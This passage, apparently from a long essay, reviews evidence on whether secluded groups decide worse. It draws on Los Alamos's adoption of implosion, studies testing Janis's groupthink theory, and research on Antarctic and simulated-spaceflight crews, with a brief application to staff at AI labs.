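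Victor Weisskopf, another physicist, thought that people had to know about the whole project to be creative. Hawkins and Groves had different loyalties, but both wrote that the colloquium did more for morale than for the spread of information. Weisskopf said of a smaller council that the feeling of knowing what was going on mattered even if it was an illusion. This should worry defenders of seclusion, because members who feel well informed work with more enthusiasm but may also see less need to ask anyone else. Janis would have recognized their confidence as a danger.

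### How implosion won

The laboratory's change of bomb design shows the value and limits of open discussion. A bomb has to bring together enough uranium or plutonium to sustain a chain reaction, and do it very quickly. In early 1943 the scientists planned to use a gun that would fire one piece into another. Neddermeyer instead suggested implosion, which meant surrounding the material with explosives that would squeeze it inward. It was difficult to make the pressure equal on all sides, and if it was stronger on one side, the material would collapse like a dead tennis ball hit with a hammer.

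Neddermeyer presented the idea of implosion in April 1943 and got little encouragement. William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of ordnance, treated it as a joke. But the Manhattan Project's policy was to pursue several solutions at once, so Oppenheimer let Neddermeyer and three volunteers experiment with TNT and steel pipes in a canyon away from the main laboratory.

Few people took much notice of implosion until September, when the mathematician John von Neumann visited as a consultant. He saw that it was related to his own work on shock waves for another wartime agency, and soon Bethe, Teller and Oppenheimer were excited about it. Teller asked one of Neddermeyer's colleagues why nobody had told him. The colleague replied that they had been working on it all along, but nobody had paid attention. The scientists had been holding colloquia since the spring, so the freedom to talk had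 not been enough to get a promising idea a proper hearing.

Having everyone on one site helped more once implosion had supporters. By the summer of 1944, theorists, chemists, metallurgists, electronics engineers and explosives experts were working on it together. Between April and July, the physicist Emilio Segrè tested plutonium from the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge and found that it gave off so many neutrons that the chain reaction would begin before a gun could bring the pieces together.

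On July 20, Oppenheimer told his administrative board to stop essentially all work on the plutonium gun and give implosion every possible priority. He set up two new divisions, which a year later had almost 35 percent of the laboratory's staff. Under the 1942 arrangements, Segrè's result might have gone to a coordinator, who would have had to decide which scientists at other universities could learn what it meant.

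The argument over design also suggests that people could disagree openly in front of their superiors. Some of the scientists wanted to even out the pressure with explosive lenses, which combine fast and slow explosives to shape the blast. Parsons thought lenses would not be ready in time. He and the chemist George Kistiakowsky argued about it in front of Groves at a meeting in early 1945, which Kistiakowsky remembered as a friendly "battle royal". Oppenheimer chose lenses, and the implosion bomb worked at its first test that July.

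The same events can also be read as evidence that leadership matters more than seclusion. Thorpe explains that the laboratory could change course quickly because its leaders had given implosion some priority since the previous fall and kept strong central control of the program. In June 1944, Oppenheimer had also put Kistiakowsky in charge of the explosives work, partly because he thought Neddermeyer was treating it as ordinary academic research.

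Some of the most important ideas at Los Alamos also came from newcomers. Von Neumann was a visitor, and James Tuck, who introduced explosive lenses, had worked on similar devices in Britain before he arrived in May 1944. The laboratory was much less isolated technically than physically, so its example is better evidence for seclusion with regular visits from outside experts than for seclusion alone. No open laboratory tried to solve the same problem, so nobody can say how much of the success came from the arrangement rather than from a huge budget and some of the best physicists in the world.

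### Exceptional teams

In *Organizing Genius* (1997), the leadership scholar Warren Bennis and the writer Patricia Ward Biederman looked for what exceptional teams have in common. Their examples included the Manhattan Project, Walt Disney's animators, the Xerox researchers who helped invent the personal computer, and the Skunk Works, Lockheed's secretive aircraft design group. They observed that such teams often worked apart from others but stayed connected to the people who funded them and used their results. The members believed intensely in their work, and their leaders protected them from bureaucracy.

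Bennis and Biederman chose teams that had succeeded and left out those that shut themselves away and produced nothing, so their book cannot show whether seclusion made success more likely. Janis relied mostly on disasters, which leaves the same gap. Bennis and Biederman also thought that great teams were optimistic rather than realistic, and admired them for it, but 't Hart saw overoptimism in the group behind Iran–Contra. If successful and failed groups share this trait, it cannot explain why their results differed.

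### Where the three views part

Followers of Janis blame insulation for poor decisions, while people who think leadership matters more expect an insulated group to decide about as well as any other with an equally good leader and procedures. Defenders of seclusion expect an isolated group to decide better if its members can talk freely, but to lose that advantage if compartmentation stops them. In their view, opening a group to outsiders while dividing it internally could make its decisions worse.

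The disagreement about moral standards is harder to settle, because free technical debate does not guarantee moral debate. The Los Alamos scientists could argue about lenses in front of a general and still leave the question of whether to build the bomb largely to others. Janis's followers would have wanted more outsiders to raise that question. People who put leadership first would say that Oppenheimer could have welcomed Wilson's meeting instead of discouraging it. Defenders of seclusion have the least to say here, since they mostly argue that isolation helps people solve problems they have already accepted.

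The case for seclusion is stronger when it comes to judging danger. People who work with a hazard every day usually know more about it than visitors do, and can discuss it in detail if they don't have to worry about who is listening. Janis's followers reply that familiarity and mutual reassurance make danger look smaller. Those who think leadership matters more would ask what happens to someone who brings bad news, particularly when the work is behind schedule.

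The three views also lead to different expectations about AI labs. If secrecy and insulation matter most, labs with similar secrets should have similar blind spots, whoever runs them. If leadership matters most, differences between chief executives should have more effect. This is at least plausible, since Thorpe and Shapin noted in 2000 that people often credited technology companies' success to the charisma of leaders such as Steve Jobs of Apple. Defenders of seclusion would pay more attention to how freely staff can talk across teams, and would take seriously insiders' claim to have better evidence about AI than their critics. It would be useful to compare two equally secretive labs with very different leaders. If staff at both labs judged the same danger in the same way, and outsiders did not, leadership would be a poor explanation for the staff's judgment.

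## Do groups cut off from outsiders decide worse?

Groups cut off from outsiders probably decide somewhat worse, but few researchers have tested this directly. The support comes mainly from a small set of famous government decisions and one study of student teams. Researchers have tested leadership and procedure more often, with more consistent results.

Most of these tests concern insulation, and their subjects were presidents' advisers, students and office workers. The tests can show whether a lack of outside views hurts a group's decisions, but not how two years in a closed facility would affect those decisions.

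### Government decisions

McCauley's reexamination of Janis's cases is the best evidence that insulation harms decisions. He started with the seven decisions in the 1982 edition of Janis's book, five of which Janis had blamed on groupthink, and split the Cuban missile crisis in two. Kennedy's advisers first agreed quickly that they needed a tough military response, and McCauley thought groupthink had played a part. They then considered carefully what form the response should take and chose a naval blockade, the decision Janis had admired.

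McCauley looked for eight conditions that might lead to groupthink, and Esser lists how many he found in each case:

| Decision | Conditions present, out of eight | McCauley's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Watergate cover-up | 8 | Groupthink |
| Escalation in Vietnam | 6 | Groupthink |
| Missile crisis: to respond with force | 6 | Groupthink |
| Bay of Pigs | 5 | Groupthink |
| Invasion of North Korea | 5 | Groupthink |
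| Pearl Harbor | 3 | Groupthink |
| Missile crisis: to choose a blockade | 5 | Sound |
| Marshall Plan | 4 | Sound |

The number of groupthink conditions present was a poor guide to whether a decision was sound. The Cuban blockade decision had as many as the Bay of Pigs, and the Marshall Plan had more than Pearl Harbor. Leaving out cohesion and an outside threat, which every case had, Aldag and Fuller report 21 conditions present and 15 absent across the six groupthink decisions (58 percent present), compared with 5 present and 7 absent across the two sound ones (42 percent). Without Watergate, the first figure drops to 50 percent.

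McCauley concluded that the best predictors of groupthink were insulation, a leader who promoted a favorite option, and members with similar backgrounds and beliefs. But he relied on Janis's own descriptions, so if Janis noticed isolation more readily in groups he already thought had failed, McCauley's analysis would repeat the error. He also had only two sound decisions for comparison, so judging one of them differently could have changed his ranking.

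In 1992, Philip Tetlock and four colleagues tried to rely less on Janis. They took his seven decisions and three more, and used a Q sort to describe how each group had worked, based on books and articles about it. In a Q sort, a rater sorts a fixed set of statements by how well each one fits the group. They then compared the results with the patterns expected from an ideal case of groupthink and from an ideally careful group.

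Their results agreed with Janis about all seven of his decisions. They also found groupthink in the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany. Two American rescue missions did not fit the pattern: President Ford's attempt to free the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship captured by Cambodian forces, and President Carter's attempt to free the hostages in Iran. Choi and Kim (1999) point out in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations* that both groups of policymakers showed far more signs of care than of groupthink, but both missions ended in embarrassment.

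Tetlock and his colleagues also estimated what had made the groups seek agreement. Faults in a group's structure and procedures had a strong effect, while cohesion and stressful circumstances had weak ones. The researchers had combined insulation, leadership and procedure in a single measure of these faults, so the strong effect could have come from any of the three, though it is often taken as support for Janis's views on insulation.

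Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth studied whether a bad decision process leads to bad results. They scored how American presidents and their advisers handled 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973. The more of Janis's seven decision-making mistakes a group made, the worse the outcome was for American interests and the more international conflict increased.

In *Antecedents of groupthink*, the political scientists Schafer and Crichlow (1996) then looked for the causes of those mistakes in the same 19 crises. They identified five conditions associated with faulty decision making: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedure, the group's overestimation of itself, closed-mindedness and pressure toward uniformity. Insulation was not among them. Neither homogeneity, which McCauley had considered one of the best predictors, nor a recent failure correlated with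 faulty decisions.

Janis counted overestimation, closed-mindedness and pressure toward uniformity as symptoms of groupthink. Unsurprisingly, groups with these symptoms also made the mistakes, but we learn little from this about what caused the problem. The findings on leadership and procedure are more informative.

In a later study, *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002), Schafer and Crichlow used published case studies to code 31 more recent decisions, made between 1975 and 1993, and asked 21 foreign policy experts to rate the outcomes. Stress, time pressure and other features of the situation mattered very little. The group's structure and how it handled information were both significantly related to the outcomes. Structure covers more than insulation, so this result has the same limitation as Tetlock's.

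In *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, Schafer and Crichlow extended the analysis to 39 decisions by nine administrations. According to Fulton's (2010) review, *Group Thinking*, they examined 11 variables describing the situation, 11 describing the group's structure and 8 describing its process, along with seven personality traits of leaders. Only one situational variable was statistically significant. Structure and process mattered again, though not every variable within them did. With 30 variables and two outcomes, about three results would look significant by chance alone, so the overall pattern deserves more trust than any single variable.

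Their chapter on the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how hard it is to separate the effect of isolation from other causes in a historical case. They described the group behind the decision as "unsystematic, warring, biased, and cloistered away", and any of these faults could have caused it to fail. The group was also quarrelsome, whereas Janis had expected an insulated group to go wrong by agreeing too readily.

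### The study of insulated teams

Moorhead and Montanari's 1986 study is the only laboratory test of insulation that Esser found. They studied 197 business students in 45 teams that had been together for about three months and competed in a management simulation. Questionnaires measured how insulated and cohesive each team was and how strongly its leader promoted a favorite option. They then used path analysis, a statistical method that estimates the strength of each link in an assumed chain of causes.

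More insulated teams discussed fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, as Janis would expect. But they also felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often, whereas Janis had expected them to feel invulnerable and neglect expert advice.

A team that knows it lacks outside information may worry and look for help. If so, insulation is most dangerous to groups that do not notice it, such as the holders of secrets Ellsberg described, who thought outsiders had nothing to tell them. Or teams with poor results may have become anxious, called in experts and come to feel cut off. Moorhead and Montanari measured how insulated the teams were but did not deliberately isolate any of them, so their study cannot rule this out.

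The insulated teams' poor decisions are also hard to explain with Janis's theory of groupthink. Choi and Kim note that in this study neither the symptoms of groupthink nor the mistakes Janis expected them to cause had a significant effect on performance. The teams may have done worse because they knew less. But the questionnaires measured some of the symptoms poorly, which could have hidden a real link between them and performance.

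Rose lists insulation among the well-tested parts of the theory and says it makes decisions worse, but he cites only this study. One study of 45 student teams, with two results for the theory and two against it, is too little to settle the question.

### Leaders and procedures in the laboratory

The evidence about leaders is more extensive. Besides the experiments by Flowers and Leana, Fodor and Smith compared 40 groups of students whose leaders scored high or low on a personality measure of the need for power. Groups with high-scoring leaders mentioned fewer facts and considered fewer proposals. In 1994, Richardson trained some leaders to be directive and others not to be. Members of groups with directive leaders censored themselves more, shielded the group from unwelcome information more often, mentioned fewer facts and reached a decision sooner.

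Aldag and Fuller object that part of this result is true almost by definition. A group will naturally consider fewer options when its leader presses his own view and discourages alternatives. To show that such leadership is harmful, an experimenter must also find that the group makes worse decisions. Turner and Pratkanis report that Flowers, Leana, and Fodor and Smith found no such harm in their experiments.

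The experiments therefore show that directive leaders narrow a discussion. The evidence that this leads to worse decisions comes mostly from the studies of foreign policy, which cannot separate cause and effect as clearly. Schafer and Crichlow's book appears to contradict Fodor and Smith, concluding that self-confident leaders with a high need for power are more likely to achieve good outcomes. Both findings could be right, since a forceful leader may hear fewer options but be better at getting the chosen one carried out.

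Experiments on procedure have had mixed but mostly favorable results. Courtright told some student groups that their members were compatible and others that they probably would not like each other. He also told some groups that cooperation was necessary and time was short. When told this, the supposedly compatible groups voiced less disagreement than the others. Kameda and Sugimori found that groups made poorer decisions when they had to be unanimous than when they needed only a majority.

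Callaway and Esser initially found no effect of procedure. When they regrouped their teams by how cohesive the members said they were, they found that highly cohesive teams without adequate procedures disagreed least and decided worst. A result that appears only after regrouping is weaker evidence than one from an analysis planned in advance. In a later experiment with Marriott, they found that procedures made groups take longer to decide but did not change the quality of their decisions. Still, researchers using different tasks and methods have reached similar conclusions about leaders and procedures, but not about insulation.

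Turner and three colleagues provide the best experimental support for Janis's idea that closeness becomes dangerous under stress. They built cohesion by having members discuss what they had in common and wear group labels. They created a threat by telling some groups that a video of their discussion would be shown in training classes if they did badly. Cohesive groups under threat made poor decisions, but so did groups with neither cohesion nor a threat.

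In another experiment, threatened groups made better decisions when they had an excuse ready in case they failed. This fits Janis's view that members agree with each other to relieve stress. It also suggests that a group under pressure may judge better if failure would not disgrace its members, whether or not they have much contact with outsiders.

### Tests since 1998

The most complete laboratory test came two years after Esser's review. Park's *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables of the groupthink model* (2000) included all 24 variables in Janis's theory. Park filmed the discussions of 64 four-person groups and had the recordings analyzed for signs of groupthink. When he tested the effect of each condition separately, Janis's predictions held in only 2 of 23 cases, compared with about one expected by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold.

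This result does much less damage to the idea that isolation matters than to the claim that Janis's whole chain of causes appears whenever its starting conditions do. According to Rose, Park's groups were students brought together for a 50-minute exercise, and nothing real depended on their decisions. Such a group has no long-standing leader to please, no shared history, and little time to become isolated from anyone.

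Ahlfinger and Esser focused their 2001 experiment on leaders who promoted a favorite option, the best-supported condition in Janis's model. They found a significant effect on only 4 of the 15 symptoms and mistakes he predicted.

Erdem's 2003 survey of 142 people in 28 teams from seven companies linked high trust among members to a greater risk of groupthink. Rose considered the survey limited because its questions did not correspond to specific parts of the theory. It nevertheless suggests that a closed social circle could raise this risk, since colleagues who are also neighbors and friends have more reason to trust each other.

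Insulation has not had a better test, so the case against it still rests mainly on the decisions Janis studied and on the student teams. An ideal experiment would give outside critics to some groups but not others, and keep their leaders, procedures and tasks the same. It would also have to last long enough for members to forget what outsiders might have told them.

### Company teams in a crisis

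Choi and Kim studied people at work, who had to live with the results of their decisions. They asked 108 employees in 30 teams at five large corporations to agree, team by team, on a crisis they had faced in the past year, such as a fire at a gas station, a typhoon that delayed a gas shipment or the sudden closure of a company's main bank. Each person then filled in a questionnaire about how the team had reached its decision, what it had done and how well it had coped.

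People who think well of their team may rate it highly on everything, which would make unrelated things look connected. To reduce this problem, Choi and Kim split each team into two subgroups and compared one subgroup's ratings of the team's behavior with the other's ratings of its performance. Contact with people outside the team correlated with performance at 0.56, while communication and the use of resources inside the team correlated at 0.16. When the same people rated both behavior and performance, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.46.

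A correlation from 30 teams is imprecise. The usual way to find its margin of error is to convert the correlation *r* to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where *n* is the number of teams. For 30 teams, the standard error is 1/√27, or 0.192. A correlation of 0.56 gives a *z* of 0.633. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, or 0.377, gives 0.256 and 1.010, and converting these back to correlations gives a 95 percent interval from 0.25 to 0.77. The same steps produce intervals for Choi and Kim's other measures:

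| What the team did or felt | Correlation with performance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contact outside the team | 0.56 | 0.25 to 0.77 |
| Confidence, unanimity and belief that it was right | 0.47 | 0.13 to 0.71 |
| Communication and use of resources inside the team | 0.16 | −0.21 to 0.49 |
| Pressure to agree | −0.19 | −0.52 to 0.18 |
| Mistakes in making the decision | −0.21 | −0.53 to 0.16 |

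The confidence intervals for outside contact and internal activity overlap between 0.25 and 0.49, so the true correlations could be the same. Overlap is only a rough test, because the same teams supplied both figures. In a formal comparison, the gap is between about 1.7 and 2.4 standard errors, depending on how strongly the two kinds of activity are assumed to be correlated. That range includes the conventional threshold of 1.96. Choi and Kim add that dividing the members differently could have produced different correlations. The gap may be real, but a second sample of 30 teams could easily fail to show it.

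The second row of the table fits poorly with Janis's view that feelings of invulnerability, unanimity and moral certainty are symptoms of groupthink. In these teams, those feelings were associated with better reported performance. Choi and Kim suggest that confidence may help a team carry out a plan, though too much could still do harm. They also acknowledge that members of teams that came through a crisis might remember being more confident and united than they were. The same problem affects the figure for outside contact, since a team that succeeded may remember its dealings with others as more effective than they were.

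Even a precise correlation would not show that outsiders improve a team's decisions, because Choi and Kim counted contact within the company as outside contact. They asked whether the team had communicated well with other teams in the company and with executives, obtained information and resources from those teams, and won the executives' support. In a closed research organization, these four questions would measure how little compartmentation there was. A team at wartime Los Alamos could have scored highly on all four without speaking to anyone outside the site.

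## What happens to crews in isolated research stations

Overwintering crews in Antarctica are far from other people, live and work in a closed group, and cannot easily leave, but they work under almost no secrecy. Researchers have studied them since the 1960s, partly to learn how astronauts might cope on long flights. These studies are most useful for checking whether isolation binds a group together and whether it makes the group stop listening to outsiders. The first question matters because Janis made cohesion a condition of groupthink.

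### A winter at Concordia

Concordia is a French and Italian station on the Antarctic plateau, 3,200 meters above sea level and 560 kilometers from its nearest neighbor. Nobody can reach it from mid-February to mid-November. *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* (Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 members of one crew there during a 10-month mission. For two weeks in each of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, they wore chest sensors that recorded when two people faced each other within about a meter and a half. At the end of each two-week period, they filled in questionnaires about it.

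The questionnaires covered loneliness, cohesion, conflict and how well people thought they were doing their own jobs. They also covered two kinds of suspicion: the belief that others are watching or gossiping about you, and the belief that they mean you harm. All six measures got worse. The researchers estimated a slope for each one, meaning its average change per unit of time:

| Measure | Scale | Slope (95% interval) | Total change over three steps |
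|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 20 to 80 | 2.42 (0.85 to 4.01) | +7 |
| Belief that others watch or gossip | 16 to 80 | 1.35 (0.07 to 3.11) | +4 |
| Belief that others mean harm | 16 to 80 | 2.35 (0.33 to 4.52) | +7 |
| Conflict | 1 to 5 | 0.35 (0.19 to 0.53) | +1.1 |
| Cohesion | 1 to 5 | −0.42 (−0.59 to −0.27) | −1.3 |
| Self-rated performance | 1 to 5 | −0.24 (−0.48 to −0.07) | −0.7 |

The last column is based on the assumption that the slopes are per questionnaire, because the main text of the article does not give the unit of time. If the slopes were monthly, cohesion would have fallen by 3.4 points over the eight months between the first and last questionnaires, on a scale whose top and bottom are only four points apart. Almost everyone would have had to start the winter near the top of the scale and end it near the bottom. If the slopes are per questionnaire, there are three steps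 and cohesion fell by 1.3 points, which is a large but believable drop.

The evidence on suspicion is weaker than the evidence on cohesion and conflict. A conventional test across all four questionnaires found no significant change in either kind of suspicion. After seeing a jump in the data between months 3 and 6, the researchers tested that interval separately. They report a p-value of 0.03 for the belief that others watch or gossip, but their figures give that value only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that suspicion fell. A two-sided test gives about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. One person had extreme scores on both scales, though the jump remained when the researchers left that person out.

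The sensors showed French and Italian crew members spending more of their time with people of their own nationality, especially by month 9. Shared language is an obvious reason. Work schedules may be another, since the sensors could not distinguish socializing from working together.

It is unclear whether total contact rose or fell. Daily contact fell between the first and last periods according to the article's results section, but tended to increase according to its discussion section. About 40 percent of the daily records for individuals show no contact, partly because some people took their sensors off, occasionally when they were avoiding company. People reported more conflict and suspicion in the periods when they had more contact, which would be easier to explain if contact had risen along with conflict.

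Cantisani and colleagues suggest that living at close quarters may do more harm than isolation. But they had no comparison group, so they cannot separate the effects of the two from each other, or from those of continuous darkness and thin air. They also describe their work as a case study of a single group. The intervals in the table reflect uncertainty about that crew's average, not how differently another crew might have fared.

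### Other winters

*Proximity measurements for objective assessments of crew cohesion* (Basner, Rennie and colleagues, 2026) analyzed data from wrist sensors worn by 21 people in two earlier Concordia crews, during the winters of 2015 and 2016. In both crews, people spent less time near each other in the second half of the mission. Time alone varied widely between individuals. In 2015, two people were alone for more than three quarters of the time the devices could have detected company, and two others for only a little over half.

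Time spent near other people is a doubtful measure of cohesion, though the researchers use it as one. According to the manufacturer, the devices detected each other at 10 to 20 meters indoors, so two people in neighboring rooms could count as together. After each winter, a physician at the station rated how good each crew member was to live with. In 2015, the people most central to the crew by the proximity measure tended to get worse ratings, and the 2016 results did not match. The later Concordia crew had also reported less cohesion in periods of more contact. The safest conclusion is that people at Concordia withdrew from each other as the winter went on, which could be a sign of trouble or a sensible way to avoid it.

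Concordia may also be a harder place to live than most stations. *The data on psychological adaptation during polar winter-overs* (Nicolas, Martinent and colleagues, 2020) gives average questionnaire scores for 14 crews at five stations. Three Concordia crews scored between 3.19 and 3.61 for cohesion, and between 2.13 and 2.44 for quarrels and hostility. Two crews at Terre Adélie, a French station on the Antarctic coast, scored about 4 for cohesion and 1.4 for hostility. The averages do not show whether any crew got better or worse over the winter, but they are a reason not to treat Concordia as typical.

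A hard winter also doesn't seem to do lasting damage to most people. In *On the Ice*, a review of four decades of research, Palinkas describes 328 Navy men who spent a winter at small American stations and 2,396 who volunteered and passed the same screening but went elsewhere. Over the following years, the men who had been to Antarctica had 20 percent fewer first hospital admissions.

### Three crews at the South Pole

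The best evidence that isolation does not always have the same result comes from the American station at the South Pole. Johnson, Palinkas and Boster, in *Informal Social Roles and the Evolution and Stability of Social Networks*, studied three crews there, each cut off for about nine months. The building, work, formal organization and length of the winter were much the same each year. Every month, crew members rated how much they interacted with each colleague, and the researchers used the ratings to map the crew's social network.

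By October, one crew was a single group. Another had loose subgroups but held together moderately well. The third had been the most unified at the start of the winter, but it had split into three groups, which the members named after the places where they spent their free time. The "library" group was mostly scientists, the "bar" group was made up of tradespeople such as carpenters, plumbers and mechanics, and there was also a "biomed" group.

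Johnson and colleagues attribute the difference to the informal roles people took on. In the united crew, everyone named the station manager as the real leader of the work. Three people organized dinners, sports and dance lessons, and a tradesman whom most of the crew regarded as its clown was friendly with both the scientists and the tradespeople. The divided crew had one main organizer of social events, who withdrew around midwinter after harassment, mainly by one other member, and nobody took over. Its members agreed at first that the station manager led the work, but by the end they disagreed about which of three people did.

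The united crew had the lowest levels of anger and tension, and the divided crew had the highest. Morale also fell much further in the divided crew. Palinkas's review, which appears to describe the same crews, adds that the divided one was more tense, depressed and angry throughout the winter. If it was already angrier while it was still united, anger may have helped to cause the split. Crews that get along also find it easier to agree on a leader or on who is funny. Three crews are too few to show whether the bad mood or the division came first.

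Remoteness and social enclosure were almost identical in all three winters, so something else must have determined whether the crew held together. The station manager's role gives some support to the view that leadership matters more than isolation, although the divided crew's manager started out with everyone's backing and lost it.

A summer expedition was another exception to the gloomy pattern at Concordia. *Leadership, adaptation, and group resilience*, an interview study of a Bulgarian team in Antarctica, reports that subgroups merged into one community with a shared identity. Team members described an approachable leader and credited national symbols and rituals with bringing them together. But summer is the easier season, and members of a successful expedition may remember it as more harmonious than it was.

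Palinkas also reports that people in the South Pole crews asked for and gave each other less and less advice over the winters of 1992 to 1994. He suggests that they avoided leaning on colleagues who faced the same strains. No rule stopped them from consulting each other, but the result could resemble compartmentation, with useful knowledge staying with one person.

### Closing towards mission control

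Headquarters is often an isolated crew's main source of outside criticism. Vadim Gushin, a psychologist at the Institute of Biomedical Problems in Moscow, used the term "psychological closing" for a crew's tendency to tell mission control less and less, and to filter what it does tell. His evidence comes from space missions and from simulated spaceflights in which volunteers live in sealed chambers.

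The longest of these experiments, Mars-500, shut six men in a 550-cubic-meter facility in Moscow for 520 days from June 2010 (*Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*). *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) reports that as the men learned to solve problems themselves, they told mission control less about their needs and made more decisions alone. As a result, controllers sometimes lacked the information they needed to decide well or give practical advice. The paper also reports that during and after a simulated loss of contact, each side began acting on guesses about what the other thought, and both became dissatisfied.

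Gushin's group then looked for the same pattern in SIRIUS-19, a 120-day simulated trip to the Moon in 2019 with three women and three men. The crew could telephone mission control during the first and last ten days. In between, every message took five minutes to arrive. The crew made or received 320 calls totaling 11 hours in the first ten days, and 34 calls totaling an hour and 17 minutes in the last ten. Video messages from the crew fell from 200 in the first week to between 115 and 120 a week at the end. The crew also mentioned problems and made requests less often. Communication picked up only for the simulated landing in the middle of the mission.

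Communication clearly fell, but the reason is unclear. The researchers suggest one explanation, that a crew has fewer questions once it knows its equipment. Someone who stops mentioning problems may be hiding them or may have none. To find out whether a crew filters its reports, researchers would need a separate record of what went wrong on board to compare with what the crew told mission control. The Moscow institute also ran both experiments in the same chambers, so the second is not an independent replication.

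The paper suggests that growing detachment can lead to groupthink, but the researchers did not look for Janis's symptoms. They measured cohesion by asking people whom they would choose to work with and whom to relax with. The score for work rose from 0.56 to 0.67 in the first weeks and stayed there. The score for leisure fell from 0.78 to 0.56 after four of the six left for the simulated landing. The SIRIUS crew therefore came closer to what Janis feared than the Concordia crews did, because it became somewhat more united at work while telling outsiders less.

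### Anger at headquarters

The American psychiatrist Nick Kanas proposed that crews also take out tension among themselves on mission control, which he called displacement. This might happen because quarreling with a crewmate they must live with for another six months is riskier than quarreling with someone over the radio.

The largest dataset on this comes from the International Space Station. In *The main phenomena of space crews' communication*, Supolkina, Shved and colleagues (2023) classified about 165,000 statements that 15 Russian cosmonauts made to mission control. On days with a heavy workload, the average number of complaints rose from 0.35 to 1.24, confrontational statements from 0.13 to 0.59, and expressions of negative emotion from 0.12 to 0.60. The cosmonauts talked more than twice as much on those days, but complaints also grew as a share of what they said, from about 6 percent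 to 8 percent.

The researchers interpret this as displacement, which they call "transference." A simpler explanation is that people complain more on bad days, and complain to mission control because it sets their schedule. Demonstrating displacement would require evidence that anger at mission control rises when crew members are angry with each other, but the researchers did not measure tension within the crew. They also accept that some of the friction comes from controllers who treat experienced cosmonauts like children.

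Interviews lend the idea some support. In *Living on the edge*, Van Puyvelde, Gijbels and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 people who had lived at polar stations, in simulated space missions or on polar treks, and found displaced emotions among the themes. Palinkas found that overwintering crews often have some conflict with outside agencies, because replacements arrive late, instructions disrupt the station's routine or people misread each other's messages.

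But crews are sometimes angry at headquarters because of something headquarters did. In 1989, Navy construction workers complained that they no longer had a clear mission in Antarctica. Officials in Washington had in fact given much of the crew's work to a civilian contractor, and the crew had to borrow tools from the contractor's employees. A psychologist who treated their complaints as displaced tension would have missed a real problem.

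Researchers have also had trouble confirming when crews are at their worst. According to one popular theory, the low point comes in the third quarter of a mission, when people realize how much time is left. The cosmonauts showed more signs of stress then, but the 2023 study calls this only a possible sign of the effect, which researchers had not confirmed in long spaceflights. Antarctic results are inconsistent too. Palinkas describes symptoms that peak at midwinter and ease in the third quarter, but also reports a group of South Pole crews whose mood stayed poor throughout the second half. The united South Pole crew cheered up from August, when the sun came back.

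### Divided crews, closed crews

At Concordia and in one South Pole winter, crews tended to split by nationality or occupation. This fits poorly with a theory that isolation makes a group cohesive and cohesion makes it uncritical. A crew whose scientists and tradespeople barely speak is unlikely to develop a shared illusion. Its members might still withhold information from each other, which would harm decisions for a different reason.

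Janis's theory could still apply in two ways. First, a clique can be cohesive even if the crew is not, so each subgroup might develop its own unchallenged opinions. Second, some crews do unite. Drawing on earlier research, Nash, Leane and Norris (2022), in *It's just that uncertainty that eats away at people*, describe a sequence in which subgroups form at a station and the whole group then settles on a common identity, though some people may end up as outcasts. The South Pole crew did not unite, so this sequence is at most a tendency.

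The evidence on closing gives more support to the view that isolation spoils judgment. The Moscow crews relied increasingly on their own knowledge and priorities, and mission control lost some of its ability to correct them. Controllers also had less information, so their decisions could suffer as well.

The simulated crews also complicate Ellsberg's account, in which people with secret information stop listening to those without it. These crews had no security clearances. They seem to have become independent because they lived with the equipment and their advisers did not. If so, a group can start to discount outsiders even without secrecy, simply because it knows its own work better. Defenders of seclusion would add that the crew may often be right. The Mars-500 crew found that it could solve problems alone without harming the mission.

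### Decisions and danger

None of these studies measured the quality of a crew's decisions or its willingness to take risks. People reported on the Concordia questionnaire whether they had reached their own goals, and someone who is lonely and tired may judge that harshly. In *Event Characteristics and Team Adaptation in Extreme Contexts*, Marques-Quinteiro, Schmutz and colleagues (2024) came somewhat closer by asking members of 21 Antarctic summer teams how well they had adapted to 86 disruptive events. Teams that changed how they planned and how they dealt with each other rated their own adaptation more highly, but nobody independent judged whether they had chosen well.

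Judgment may suffer in isolated stations. At McMurdo, the largest American station, about half of the overwintering crew members interviewed in 1989 said they had trouble with concentration or memory. Van Puyvelde and colleagues warn that people are seldom aware of how fatigue and isolation affect them. But they also note that research has found no unequivocal evidence that performance falls during spaceflight, although astronauts' accounts and records of errors suggest that performance tests may miss some problems. Poor sleep could explain such problems as easily as isolation could.

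The evidence about risk is mostly anecdotal. Several members of McMurdo's search-and-rescue team, the people at the station best trained to recognize the danger, once left for a weekend on Mount Erebus, a nearby volcano, and told nobody because the trip broke the safety rules. Bad weather delayed their return. When they got back, the rest of the station, who lived in the same isolation, ostracized them for endangering both themselves and the less qualified people who would have had to search for them without outside help.

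## Moral objection at Los Alamos and Chicago in 1945

The Manhattan Project is a better test of how isolation affects moral judgment than the polar crews, because overwintering crews keep few secrets and the studies of them hardly touch on the subject. Many of the project's scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By early 1945 Germany was losing the war and that fear had faded, so they had reason to reconsider the purpose of their work. Scientists at Los Alamos and at the Chicago Met Lab had the same employer and worked under much the same secrecy, but those at Los Alamos lived behind fences on a mesa, while those in Chicago lived in a large city.

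Comparing Los Alamos with Chicago comes unusually close to a controlled comparison, though the two laboratories also differed in their leaders, staff and workloads. Janis's model predicts more objection at Chicago, while Bandura's account of moral disengagement predicts more at Los Alamos, where scientists knew more about the project. Scientists at Chicago protested far more, but isolation is only one of several possible reasons.

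### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

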